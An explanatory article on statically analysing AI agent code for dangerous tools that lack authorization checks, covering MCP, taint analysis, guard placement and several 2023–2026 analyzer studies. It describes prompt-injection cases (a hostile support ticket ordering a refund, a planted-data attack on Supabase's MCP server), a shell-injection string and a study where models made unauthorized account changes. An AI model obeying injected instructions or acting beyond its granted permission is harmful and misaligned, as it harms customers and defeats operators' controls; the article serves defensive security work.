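# Static analysis of AI agent code for dangerous tools that lack authorization checks

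## What is an unguarded tool, and what can be learned by reading the code?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next and then does it. The model only produces text. Ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold, builds its prompts, reads its replies and carries out the actions they specify. It does so through tools, which are functions that the scaffold lets the model call by name, with arguments that the model writes. Some tools do things like fetch a weather forecast, but others pay out money, delete records or run commands on a computer, and some of these don't check whether the caller has permission.

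Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. Programmers have long used it to find bugs and security holes in software, and in 2026 several research groups applied it to agents. An analyzer that could reliably find dangerous tools that lack authorization checks would let a developer fix them before the agent handles a customer's money. How well an analyzer can do this depends on how a model's request becomes a function call and on what counts as a check.

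### From the model's reply to a function call

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes an agent's core loop. The scaffold first sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. The model replies with either a final answer or the name of a tool and arguments for it. If it names a tool, a part of the scaffold called the dispatcher looks up the name in the registry (the program's table of tools) and calls the matching function with those arguments. The scaffold adds the function's result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

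As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." Its output has no effect on the world until ordinary code acts on it, and static analysis can examine that code if the source is available, however unpredictable the model is. The exception is a few tools, such as web search and code execution, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. For those, the developer's source contains little more than the setting that turns them on.

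OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange and lists refunding a lost order as one task a tool might handle. If the tool name is `send_email`, one of its sample dispatchers calls the email function with the recipient and text the model supplied, without any further check. The sample is teaching code and omits much that a product would need, but it shows how few lines can connect a model to an action that cannot be undone.

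Consider a small customer-support agent for an online shop, in Python. The listing omits the schemas and the error handling.

```python
import json, subprocess
from shop import model, tickets, payments

def read_ticket(ticket_id):
    return tickets.get(ticket_id).text

def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    return "refund issued"

def run_report(period):
    command = "sales-report --period " + period
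    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True).stdout

TOOLS = {"read_ticket": read_ticket, "issue_refund": issue_refund, "run_report": run_report}

def handle(messages):
    while True:
        reply = model.ask(messages, TOOLS)
        if reply.tool_name is None:
            return reply.text
        result = TOOLS[reply.tool_name](**json.loads(reply.arguments))
        messages += [reply, result]
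```

`TOOLS` is the registry, and the dispatcher is the single line that looks up `reply.tool_name` in it and calls the function found there. `read_ticket` returns what a customer wrote. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and pays that amount without checking who placed the order, what it cost, or whether the shop has already refunded it. `run_report` appends text to a command and passes the result to the operating system's shell. A shell treats a semicolon as a separator between commands, so if the model supplies `june; rm -r orders`, the program produces the June report and then deletes the `orders` directory.

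### When the tool lives in another program

The shop's agent has its tools in the same file as the loop, but an agent's tools are often in a different program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, lets an agent discover and call tools provided by separate programs called servers. The application the user sees is the host, and it contains a client that exchanges messages with the server. The client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs its own function and returns the result. The server may be a process on the same laptop or a remote service. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software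 kits when it released the current version in July.

The authorization check can sit in either the client or the server, and the developer of each may assume that the other has handled it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant chapter of the specification, states that servers "must" validate their inputs and implement proper access controls, and that clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. In documents of this kind, "must" is binding and "should" is a strong recommendation, so a client that never asks for confirmation can still conform. The protocol also cannot force a server's developer to write the access controls, so someone has to check whether they exist.

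### Consequential actions and the code that can stop them

A consequential action is an operation whose effects outside the program can be harmful or hard to undo, such as a payment, a deletion, a sent message or a shell command. Deciding which functions qualify takes some judgement, as MCP's tool labels show. A server can label a tool with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", where "destructive" is the opposite of only adding something. A developer could honestly label `issue_refund` as non-destructive because a refund adds a line to a ledger, even though it also pays out money. A tool with no labels counts as potentially destructive by default. Labels do not prevent a call, however, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warns in a post about them that a server can claim a tool is read-only "and delete your files anyway".

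A guard is code that can stop a consequential action before it happens. Agents use four kinds of guard, which are easy to confuse.

Authorization means deciding whether a particular caller may perform a particular action on a particular resource. For `issue_refund`, this would involve identifying the customer the agent is serving, looking up who placed the order, and refusing the refund if they are not the same person or if the amount is more than the shop's rules let the agent refund.

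Human approval lets a person refuse a tool call before it runs, but it tends to require extra work from the developer. Anthropic's ready-made tool runner executes tools as soon as the model calls them, and Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* directs developers who want human approval to write the tool-calling loop themselves instead.

Input validation checks the form of the arguments, such as whether the amount is a positive number or the report period is the name of a month. OpenAI's strict mode does part of this by making the model's arguments match the schema.

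Sandboxing runs the code in a confined environment, such as a container with no network connection and no access to the order database. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. This is reasonable for `run_report`, but it doesn't protect `issue_refund`, which has to reach an outside payment system to work.

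A tool can have one of these and lack another. Suppose the shop's developer makes `issue_refund` reject negative amounts and anything over 200 dollars. The tool now has input validation but still no authorization. A customer can still trigger a 150-dollar refund on somebody else's order, or on an order the shop has already refunded.

Approval and authorization are harder to keep apart, because a click on "allow" feels like permission. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines seventeen security advisories for flaws that vendors have since fixed. In each, a lasting effect fell outside the scope of an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy that was in place. In five of them, the approval remained valid after a change to something it depended on, such as a script or a configuration entry, so a person could approve one script and the agent could run another. The paper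 also reports an experiment on simulated retail-support tasks in which the permission to act on an account lapsed immediately before the first change. Without extra protection, models from four families (Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet) made unauthorized changes in all three of their runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave those runs full marks. Three runs per model is a small sample, but the result is unsurprising if no code checks the permission again at the moment of the change.

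### The standard names for a missing check

MITRE, an American research non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software faults. Security tools commonly cite CWE numbers in their reports. Three of the entries are relevant to agent tools.

MITRE's *CWE-862*, missing authorization, covers programs that perform no authorization check when someone tries to access a resource or perform an action. `issue_refund` has this weakness. MITRE's first example is a function that looks up employees in a database. It blocks SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into an input, but returns the record to anyone who asks. Like the shop's 200-dollar limit, this protection validates the input without checking whether the caller is authorized.

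MITRE's *CWE-863*, incorrect authorization, covers checks that exist but give the wrong result. Its example is a medical-records page that uses a cookie to determine whether a visitor may read a patient's history. The cookie is stored in the visitor's own browser, where the visitor can edit it. The equivalent mistake is easy to make in an agent. For example, `issue_refund` could take a third argument, `customer_id`, and compare it with the owner of the order. The model supplies `customer_id`, so anyone who can influence the model can influence the result of the check, even though the check looks proper in the code.

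MITRE's *CWE-306*, missing authentication for a critical function, covers programs that never establish who is calling. Without authentication, a program has little basis for authorization, which is deciding what the caller may do. If the shop moved its tools to an MCP server that took requests from anyone, the server would have this weakness. According to MITRE, this commonly happens when developers authenticate users on the main channel and then open another channel that they assume is private.

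MITRE rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis as "Limited" for all three entries. It explains that analyzers can recognize common authorization libraries but have difficulty with custom schemes, and may wrongly flag functions that the designer meant to leave open to everyone.

### Who or what can trigger the refund

The missing check on `issue_refund` matters because several ordinary events can produce a bad call.

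In a hostile ticket, a customer complains about a late parcel, then adds a sentence telling the assistant to refund order 1182 in full. `read_ticket` places that sentence in the conversation, and the model may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it is processing. In 2025, a team at General Analysis demonstrated it on the MCP server of Supabase, a database company. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the team planted instructions in data fields. When a developer used an AI agent to read those fields, the instructions directed the agent to copy private data from the database into a text field that the attacker could see.

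Even without an attacker, a model that misinterprets a long conversation can supply the wrong order number or add an extra zero to the amount, and the function will issue the refund. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. In its example, a refund function takes no parameters and the surrounding code supplies the order number. This prevents the model from supplying the wrong order number, but the model still chooses when to call the function.

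Callers other than the model can also reach a tool, because a function that a server exposes to a network will run for anyone who sends the right request. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, located 7,973 live servers and found that 3,233 of them (40.55%) offered tools with no authentication. Most of the ones they sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive behind them. One was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The protocol's history is probably part of the reason. The first version of MCP, in which servers mostly ran on the user's own machine, did not require authentication for remote servers, and MITRE notes that authorization weaknesses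 can arise when a program written for one user moves to an environment with many.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 640 live MCP servers during July 2026 and counted 687 tool instances across them that offered shell execution with no access controls. These are the closest real examples of tools like `run_report`. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the 414 actively tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard scheme for delegating access. Some of those servers may still restrict access, since Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of servers in their own sample relied on fixed tokens or API keys instead.

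### Reading code instead of running it

A typical analyzer first parses the program into a syntax tree, in which every function, call and argument is a node with its parts beneath it. The analyzer can answer some questions from the tree alone, such as whether any call to `subprocess.run` sets `shell=True` (one does, inside `run_report`). Semgrep, a widely used analyzer, works largely by matching templates for code like this against the tree.

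Other questions depend on how parts of the code connect. A call graph is the analyzer's map of which functions can call which others. For the shop's agent, it should contain an arrow from `handle` to each of the three tools, even though `handle` doesn't mention any by name. Data-flow analysis follows values instead of calls. Here, `reply.arguments` supplies `period`, which becomes part of `command`, which reaches the shell.

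The source of such a path is the point where untrusted data enters, here the model's reply, and the sink is the sensitive operation, here the shell call. A sanitizer is a step between them that makes the data harmless, such as Python's `shlex.quote`, which wraps text so that the shell takes it as one plain argument. Taint analysis searches for paths that run from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitizer. CodeQL, another common analyzer, can follow data from one function into the next to a limited extent, which is often necessary to connect a model's reply with a shell call elsewhere in the program.

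An analyzer's precision is the share of its reports that are real problems, and its recall is the share of real problems that it reports. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested their analyzer for Python agents on a set of 42 known vulnerabilities that they had assembled. It produced 46 reports, of which 40 were right, so its precision was 87% (40/46) and its recall was 95% (40/42). Semgrep produced ten reports on the same set, all of them right, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 24%. A developer's choice between the two depends partly on how much work triage takes, meaning the sorting of real problems from false alarms. An analyzer is sound if it never misses a violation of the property it checks, within its stated assumptions.

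Testing, by contrast, means running the program on chosen inputs and observing what it does. This shows the program's real behaviour, including the effects of its configuration, but only on the inputs tried, and a thorough test of `issue_refund` issues real refunds unless someone first builds a fake payment system. Static analysis can cover paths that no test has exercised, without issuing any refunds, but it misses anything that is not in the source. Padilla raises this objection to earlier studies of MCP servers, since source code cannot reveal the access controls that operators add when they deploy a server. The July 2026 version of MCP strengthens the objection. Requests over HTTP now carry the tool's name in a header, and according to Model Context Protocol, a gateway in front of the server can use that header to authorize calls. An analyzer given only the server's code would then report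 a missing check even though the gateway performs it.

Run-time enforcement is itself a guard, since it is code in the live agent that intercepts each tool call and refuses some of them. A permission gate is a single guard of this kind through which every tool call is meant to pass. It can check the actual arguments and the actual user, which a static analyzer doesn't have. But it protects only the calls that go through it, and only if it runs before the action, and both conditions depend on how the code is written. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the source of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer with all of that person's privileges, and gives the example of a permission gate placed after the side effect it should control. The paper argues that in an agent with that much power, a missing check is "a direct path from untrusted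 input to a privileged action on the host".

The two faulty tools in the shop's agent require different kinds of analysis. An analyzer can find the fault in `run_report` by searching for a path that should not be there. The fault in `issue_refund` is harder to find because it is a missing authorization check. Cleaning the tool's arguments would not help, since 1182 is a well-formed order number. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents an analyzer built for MCP servers, but it covers authorization only where the fault takes the form of an unsafe data flow. Work on ordinary web applications, in *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), suggests that an analysis for authorization must establish whom a value belongs to as well as whether it is tainted.

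## How does taint analysis trace the model's words to a dangerous operation?

The `run_report` tool appends whatever the model supplies to a shell command, and taint analysis is the usual way to find such faults. The analyzer keeps a tainted set of variables that may contain untrusted data and updates it line by line. Someone must first list the sources, sinks and sanitizers. Pysa, Facebook's open-source analyzer for Python, lets users write these lists. Each of its rules pairs one or more sources with one or more sinks, according to *pysa basics* in Pyre's documentation.

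The algorithm is short:

1. Put every source in the tainted set.
2. At each assignment, add the variable on the left if the expression on the right uses a tainted variable. Otherwise remove it, since it now holds something else.
3. Treat the result of a sanitizer as clean.
4. Report a path whenever a tainted value arrives at a sink.
5. Repeat the pass until nothing changes.

Let IN be the tainted set just before an assignment `x = e`, and OUT the set just after it. Then OUT = IN ∪ {x} if `e` carries taint, and OUT = IN − {x} if it doesn't. If several lines can run immediately before a given line, its IN is the union of their OUT sets. Step 5 repeats the process because a later line in a loop can affect an earlier one. The repetition always ends because the set at each line can only grow from one pass to the next and the program has a finite number of variables.

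### The algorithm on `run_report`

Here `period` is the source and the shell call is the sink.

| Line | Tainted set afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `def run_report(period):` | `period` | The model supplies this value |
| `command = "sales-report --period " + period` | `period`, `command` | The right-hand side uses `period` |
| `subprocess.run(command, shell=True, ...)` | `period`, `command` | `command` reaches the shell, so the analyzer reports a path |

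If the developer wraps `period` in `shlex.quote()`, the second line no longer adds `command` to the set, and the report disappears. But a sanitizer works only for a particular kind of sink, so quoting text for a shell doesn't make it safe in a database query.

Now suppose a developer freezes the report to a single month while testing:

```python
def run_report(period):
    period = "june"
    command = "sales-report --period " + period
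    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

The set again starts as `period`, but the first assignment replaces the model's text with a constant, which empties the set. `command` stays clean, so the analyzer reports nothing. A template that matches `shell=True` would flag both versions.

In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) uses the same contrast to argue that the presence of a dangerous operation is, on its own, little evidence that a tool is unsafe. Cui adds an example of a tool that checks its input against a list of allowed values. In the shop's tool, this check would be a line that returns early unless `period` is the name of a month. The tool would then be safe, but the algorithm above would still report it, because the check doesn't change `period` and so doesn't remove it from the set. An analyzer needs an extra way to recognize such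 checks. Cui's analyzer, AgentSecGraph, keeps the path and records that a guard may apply to it, but doesn't judge whether the guard works.

### From one function to a whole program

Everything in the table happens inside one function, so the analysis is fast and fairly simple. But programmers often put the dangerous call in a helper function. If `run_report` passed `command` to `run_shell`, an analyzer that examined each function separately would detect a tainted value leaving `run_report` and a shell call in `run_shell` with an argument of unknown origin, but would not connect them.

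The analyzer could connect the two by reanalyzing the helper at every call, but this would take a lot of computation in a large program. Most analyzers that work across functions instead write a short summary of what each function does with taint, then reuse it at each call. According to Pyre's *Implementation Details*, Pysa's summaries record which arguments reach a sink, which sources the function returns, and which arguments pass their taint on to the return value.

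The analyzer summarizes a function using the summaries of the functions it calls. In an example from *Do You Speak My Language* (Elsayed, 2021), a function named `fetchData` puts its argument into a database query, so its summary marks that argument as a sink. A wrapper that only passes its argument to `fetchData` gets the same mark. If a web page passes user-controlled text to the wrapper, the analyzer can then report it without looking inside either function again. *Pysa*, Facebook's post introducing the tool, describes building these summaries through repeated rounds of analysis.

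For the shop's agent, the summaries would look like this:

| Function | Arguments that reach a sink | Untrusted data it returns | Arguments that affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | none | the customer's text | `ticket_id`, which selects the ticket |
| `run_report` | `period`, at the shell | none of its own | `period`, through the command's output |
| `issue_refund` | none on a standard list of sinks | none | none |
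| `model.ask` | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The last row determines whether the analyzer can connect a hostile ticket to the shell. Suppose a shop employee starts the conversation, so `messages` is clean at first and only the ticket text is untrusted. Suppose also that the analyzer knows which functions the dispatcher can call, which is difficult to determine. On the first pass through the loop in `handle`, `reply` is clean. `result` becomes tainted because the dispatcher may have called `read_ticket`, and the last line of the loop adds `result` to `messages`. On the second pass, `model.ask` receives tainted messages. If taint passes through the model, `reply` becomes tainted, then its arguments, then `period`, and the analyzer reports the shell call. If it doesn't, the analyzer stops tracking the taint at `model.ask` and reports nothing.

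When an ordinary library function's code is too hard to analyze, a person can write its summary by hand. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) instead uses a language model to write the summaries and a checker that tries to prove that the flows they rule out cannot happen. This method needs the function's code. The code for `model.ask` sends text to a server and receives text back, but whatever links the two is in the model's weights.

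### Which values count as untrusted

In a web application, the main sources are the places where a visitor's data comes in, such as form fields. An agent has several more sources.

The model's output is the most obvious source of tainted data. An analyzer can instead start from a tool's parameters, which hold the same data after the dispatcher has unpacked it, and so avoid analyzing the dispatcher. Starting from the text that the agent retrieves, such as tickets, web pages and the results of other tools, covers more of an attack because an outsider's instructions enter there. But the analyzer then has to follow the data through the model.

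Memory makes the path even longer. If the shop's agent saved notes about each customer, a sentence from a hostile ticket could end up in a note and return to the conversation weeks later, apparently written by the agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a defence that runs alongside the agent and marks as untrusted everything the model writes after reading untrusted text. Only a procedure outside the model can remove the mark.

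An analyzer can also treat the model as the end of the path. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* lists an experimental query that looks for possible prompt injection in Python code. GitHub's post on the release of CodeQL 2.26.0 (July 2026) announced a query for JavaScript and TypeScript that reports user-supplied values flowing into a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. These queries trace data into the model, but to find the fault in `run_report`, an analyzer must trace the model's output.

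### Does taint pass through the model?

An analyzer that treats a model's whole output as tainted whenever the prompt contains untrusted text will flag harmless code. For example, a program might send a customer's review to a model, get back a score from 1 to 5, and use the score in a file name. An attacker can change the score but can't put a command in it. But treating the output as clean makes the analyzer miss every attack that goes through the model.

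Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, tried to replace this choice with a separate summary for each prompt. They write a call to a model as o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ]), where T is a prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the values the program inserts into it, and o is the output. Their method, PRISM, labels each inserted value by how it shows up in the output: word for word, as a paraphrase, as a summary, only as a signal such as a score, or not at all. The output counts as tainted if any tainted value left a trace in it.

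The prompts came from real Python programs on GitHub and were filled with plausible values, then run. Language models from three families labeled 8,119 pairs of inserted value and output. Only 7.0% of the values left no trace in the output, so the cautious assumption is usually right about the model, at least if any trace counts.

Whether an attacker can exploit a traced path depends heavily on the form of the model's output. Xu and colleagues also assembled 353 combinations of an inserted value and a sink, and had reviewers judge whether an attacker who controlled the value could get text of their choosing to the sink. The reviewers said yes for seven of the eight combinations in which the model turned the value into a shell command, and for none of the eleven in which it wrote a general summary.

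The reviewers answered yes for 110 of the 353 combinations overall. Flagging all 353 gives a precision of 31.2%, which is just the share of dangerous combinations, and a recall of 100%. PRISM reached 72.5% and 93.6% with the best of the four language models tried for the last part of the path. The gap in precision is less impressive than it looks because the baseline doesn't trace the code between the model's output and the sink, while PRISM has a language model trace it. An ordinary taint analyzer that assumed taint always passes through the model would also trace that code, and would probably have done much better than 31.2%. The paper also reports 17 false alarms and 17 misses for PRISM, but its precision and recall imply about 39 and 7.

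A more basic problem is that the labels describe how a model handled ordinary values, not the malicious ones an attacker would supply. A model may ignore a customer's name in every normal run and still follow an instruction typed into the name field. The reviewers judged that an attacker could reach the sink in four of the 30 combinations labeled "Ignored".

The answer can also change when the developer switches models. For a further test, Xu and colleagues went through the closed prompt-injection reports for OpenClaw, the personal agent, and tried each attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked. They attribute the rest to safety training in the models, so the path had closed although the vulnerable code was the same. (PRISM classified all six correctly, both before and after the developers' fixes.)

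*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* argues that whether a piece of text influences a model's later decisions is "undecidable in general", so it accepts some false alarms to avoid missing any influence. In the shop's agent, once the conversation contains one ticket, this approach taints every later reply and every argument of every tool. The analyzer would get the same result by skipping the model and treating all tool parameters as sources. For an agent that reads any outside text, that shortcut loses very little and is much easier to build.

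### Call chains without data flow

LLMSmith, the earliest of the well-known analyzers, does not track data at all. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) built it for *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* to look for remote code execution, where an attacker can run code of their choice on somebody else's machine. They applied it to 11 frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build applications around a language model.

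LLMSmith works backwards from a function that executes code, such as Python's `exec`. It searches the framework's files for that name, builds a call graph for just the files that contain it, and finds the callers. It then repeats the search with each caller's name until it reaches a function that the framework offers to application developers. In LangChain, a popular framework, one chain ran from `exec` through a tool for running Python back to `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which developers use to let people ask questions about a table of data. Some links in such chains are implicit because the framework calls a tool through a parent class, so the tool's name doesn't appear in the call. LLMSmith has special rules for these links and recovered six of the eight in its results.

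LLMSmith's narrow search extracted 51 call chains in under a minute. PyCG, the general call-graph builder that LLMSmith is based on, found 13 and ran past the one-hour limit on four of the frameworks. Liu and colleagues then checked by hand whether an attacker could control what reached the end of each chain, and for 44 of the 51 they could construct an attack that ran arbitrary code. The other seven failed for reasons such as a mistaken match between two functions with the same name, an argument that no attacker could influence, or a container that isolated the code. Data-flow analysis could have removed some of these chains automatically, but the researchers chose a faster search instead.

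The work found 20 vulnerabilities. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 received CVE identifiers, the public numbers for known security flaws. The team also attacked 51 potentially affected applications and succeeded against 17.

Leaving out data flow worked well here partly because many of these frameworks existed in 2023 to run model-written code, so a call chain from the public function to `exec` usually did carry the model's text. The chains were also short, with average lengths between two and six calls. A call chain is much weaker evidence in an agent with dozens of ordinary tools. It would be identical for the original `run_report` and the version with the constant.

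### Starting from the model's reply

*TaintP2X*, a paper by He, Wang and colleagues for a software-engineering conference in April 2026, adds the missing data flow and looks for more kinds of fault. It treats the model's output as the source of taint. The paper lists 97 functions through which Python programs get text from a model, 49 from model providers and 48 from intermediary libraries. Developers often wrap these functions in their own, so a language model reads the surrounding code and adds the wrappers to the list. Pysa then traces the output to any of more than 236 sinks, including commands, database queries, file operations and network requests.

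Starting at the model's output avoids the question of what the model does with its input, but it also includes paths where no outsider can influence the reply, which pose little threat. TaintP2X therefore checks the prompt and drops the path if the prompt consists only of fixed text. A language model then inspects each remaining path for sanitizers and judges whether they work.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities, while LLMSmith found 17. Almost all of the difference comes from kinds of vulnerability that LLMSmith doesn't look for. Of the 22 code-injection vulnerabilities in the set, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17, so tracking the data barely improved recall for that kind. It should improve precision more, but this comparison did not measure false alarms.

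He and colleagues also ran the analyzer on 4,772 public repositories and measured what each part contributed. With the extended list of sources but no filtering, it reported 263 paths, of which 95 were real, a precision of 36%. Having a language model inspect the paths left 85 real ones and 47 false ones. The rule about fixed prompts removed 11 more false paths but also seven real ones. This left 78 real paths out of 114, a precision of 68%. Elsewhere, the paper gives its total as 101 paths in 75 repositories, which matches neither the 78 nor the 114. The team submitted 40 of its findings to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by the time of publication.

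Finding a sanitizer on the path isn't enough, as one of the cases shows. A component of ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows, checked model-written Python code against a list of forbidden functions before running it. The list included `open`, the usual way to write a file, but omitted `io.FileIO`, which can also write files, and the researchers used it to create a file on the host. An analyzer that accepted any function named `sanitize_code` as a sanitizer would have judged this program safe.

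### Starting from the tool's parameters

Agent Audit, the analyzer by Zhang and colleagues, takes a shortcut by starting inside the tools. It treats function parameters, replies from certain model calls, and data from web requests as sources. It then builds a graph of how data moves through the function, looks for sanitizers, and searches the graph for a route from a source to a dangerous call such as `eval` or `subprocess.run`.

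Almost every function has parameters, so treating them all as equally suspect would produce a flood of reports. Agent Audit therefore gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 inside a function that the developer has marked as a tool and at 0.55 in any other function. The analyzer recognizes tools by 12 patterns, mostly labels that developers write above a function when using frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI. Findings that score at least 0.92 go in the most urgent tier, those from 0.60 up to 0.92 are warnings, those from 0.30 up to 0.60 are informational, and the rest are hidden.

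By these rules, Agent Audit would probably report the shop's `run_report` only as information, because the shop lists its tools in a plain dictionary that matches none of the published examples. The treatment of sanitizers is riskier. When Agent Audit detects one, it multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers a finding inside a tool from 0.90 to 0.18 and hides it, unless another adjustment raises the score again. That is reasonable for `shlex.quote`, but the list of sanitizers also includes `isinstance`, which checks only a value's type and would accept `june; rm -r orders` as a string.

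The tracking stops at the edge of each function. If the shop moved its shell call into a helper, `run_shell`, Agent Audit could still report the helper because the helper's own parameter counts as a source. But the report would have the lower score, and Agent Audit couldn't determine whether the argument came from the model or from a constant elsewhere in the program.

Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws in a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built themselves from 22 code samples, while Semgrep found 10. However, 22 of the flaws have little to do with tracing data through tools. Twelve are passwords or keys left in files, and ten are problems in MCP configurations, such as access to too much of the disk. Agent Audit has separate scanners for both. Semgrep found one of the twelve and none of the ten, so it found nine of the remaining 20 flaws. Agent Audit found at least 19 of those 20,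 which is still a clear lead, but about two to one instead of four to one.

The paper reports a recall of 29.7% for Bandit, a common security checker for Python, but this counts only 37 flaws (11 found and 26 missed). Over all 42 flaws, Bandit's recall would be 26%, which doesn't change the ranking. All six of Agent Audit's false alarms came from its rules for MCP configurations, so its data tracking raised none on this benchmark. But the 22 samples were chosen for their flaws, so they offer few chances to raise a false alarm about a safe tool.

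Cui reports results for AgentSecGraph, which also starts from tool parameters and other outside inputs but traces data only within single functions. It found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 67 repositories and recovered a path from an input to 41% of them. The share was 84% for writing files but only 11% for calls to external tools and 2% for controlling a browser. Operations without a path may still be unsafe, since the data may have come from another function or through a framework that the analyzer doesn't support.

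A path also does not prove that a tool is unsafe. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from these projects in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because they had protections or limits on their use.

### Why `issue_refund` produces no report

Taint analysis with its usual lists reports nothing for `issue_refund`. `order_id` and `amount` are tainted and go straight to `payments.refund`, but one shop's own payment function won't be on a ready-made list of sinks. Those lists exist mainly to catch injection, in which data changes the meaning of a command, a query or a path. An order number doesn't do that, because the payment system processes it the same way whoever typed it.

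A developer could add `payments.refund` to the list. The analyzer would then report the tool, and it would go on reporting it after the developer had fixed the fault:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    if orders.owner(order_id) != session.customer_id:
        return "refused"
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    return "refund issued"
```

The new check blocks refunds on other customers' orders. It doesn't change `order_id` or `amount`, and it shouldn't, because a refund tool has to pass on the order number it receives. The tainted set at the payment call is the same with or without the check, so the basic algorithm gives the same result for both versions.

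## Can an analyzer see that an authorization check is missing?

Taint analysis cannot distinguish the faulty refund tool from the repaired one because it tracks values, while the repair changes which lines can run. To find missing checks, an analyzer has to examine control flow, the possible orders in which a program's lines run. It must verify that the program never reaches the payment without first passing a suitable check.

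The difficulty predates AI agents. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) describes a web application that deletes its table of users only if the visitor is an administrator. The database command is fixed text, so no untrusted data reaches it, and taint analysis gives the same result if the developer forgets the administrator check. Tools still tend to specialize in one kind of fault. The MCP analyzer by Hou and colleagues looks for unsafe data flows, whereas FLINT, the web application analyzer in *Suspected Until Inspected*, covers authorization but not injection.

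### The property to establish

A guard dominates an action if every path from the start of the function to the action goes through the guard. For an agent's tool, the property to check for is that a guard dominates the consequential action and can refuse it. The guard must also check the right thing. The definition FLINT uses requires the check to concern the logged-in caller and the particular object, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. For example, permission to read an order is not enough to refund it.

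The computation resembles taint tracking with one operation reversed. Let IN be the set of permissions that the program is certain to have checked just before a line, and OUT the set just after it. The set starts empty, and passing a check adds a permission. If several lines can run immediately before line n, then

IN(n) = ⋂ OUT(p), taken over every such line p.

Where code paths merge, the analyzer keeps a permission in the set of checked permissions only if it was checked on every path, because one unchecked path makes the action unsafe. Taint analysis takes the union instead, because a value is suspect if it is tainted on any path.

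In the repaired `issue_refund`, the program can reach the payment only by passing the comparison between the order's owner and the current customer. The set at the payment therefore contains "this customer may refund this order", and the property holds. Now suppose the developer adds an option for goodwill refunds:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, goodwill=False):
    if not goodwill:
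        if orders.owner(order_id) != session.customer_id:
            return "refused"
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    return "refund issued"
```

Two routes now lead to the payment, and only one includes the permission check. The intersection is empty, so the analyzer reports the tool. The report is correct because the model fills in `goodwill`, so anyone who can influence the model can skip the check. If the first condition were `if not session.is_manager`, only managers could skip it, which the shop may well intend. FLINT treats these cases differently, disregarding a check that the client can choose to bypass but accepting an exception that depends on the caller's own role.

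### Assuming the worst in both directions

An analyzer often can't determine which function a call will reach. Suppose the shop's configuration file decides whether `payments` is the live payment system or a fake one for testing. The analyzer has only the source, so it must assume that the call may move real money. If the same file also decides whether `access.check(order_id)` runs the real ownership check or a development version that lets everyone through, the analyzer must assume the development version.

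When an analyzer can't tell which function a call will run, it has to assume that the call may reach a dangerous action, but it can't assume that the call will reach a guard. An ordinary call graph includes every function that a call might reach, so it can be used to find the payment but not to confirm that the check runs. An analyzer that uses it for both will connect `access.check` to the real ownership check, accept the tool, and miss the configuration in which anyone can get a refund.

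This caution causes false alarms about guards that do run. To limit them, FLINT computes the result twice, first counting only the checks it has verified and then adding most of those it could neither confirm nor refute. FLINT clears an action that is guarded in the first computation and reports a definite finding if the action is unguarded even in the second. Any other action becomes a lead for a person to follow up.

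FLINT cleared 43% of the 786 request handlers in five whole web applications and reported definite findings in 49%. Its developers read the 24 findings in one of its highest-ranked groups and judged eight to be real or plausible, seven to have little impact, and nine to be wrong.

### Where the check sits

The same ownership check can protect the refund or fail to, depending on its position.

| Position of the check | Effect on the refund | What the analyzer needs |
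|---|---|---|
| After the payment | None, since the money has gone | The order of the two calls |
| On one branch | Protects only that branch | Every path to the payment |
| In a decorator, a wrapper written above the function | Protects the tool if the wrapper checks first and can refuse | The wrapper's code |
| In the dispatcher | Protects every call that goes through the dispatcher | Every route by which a caller can reach the tool |
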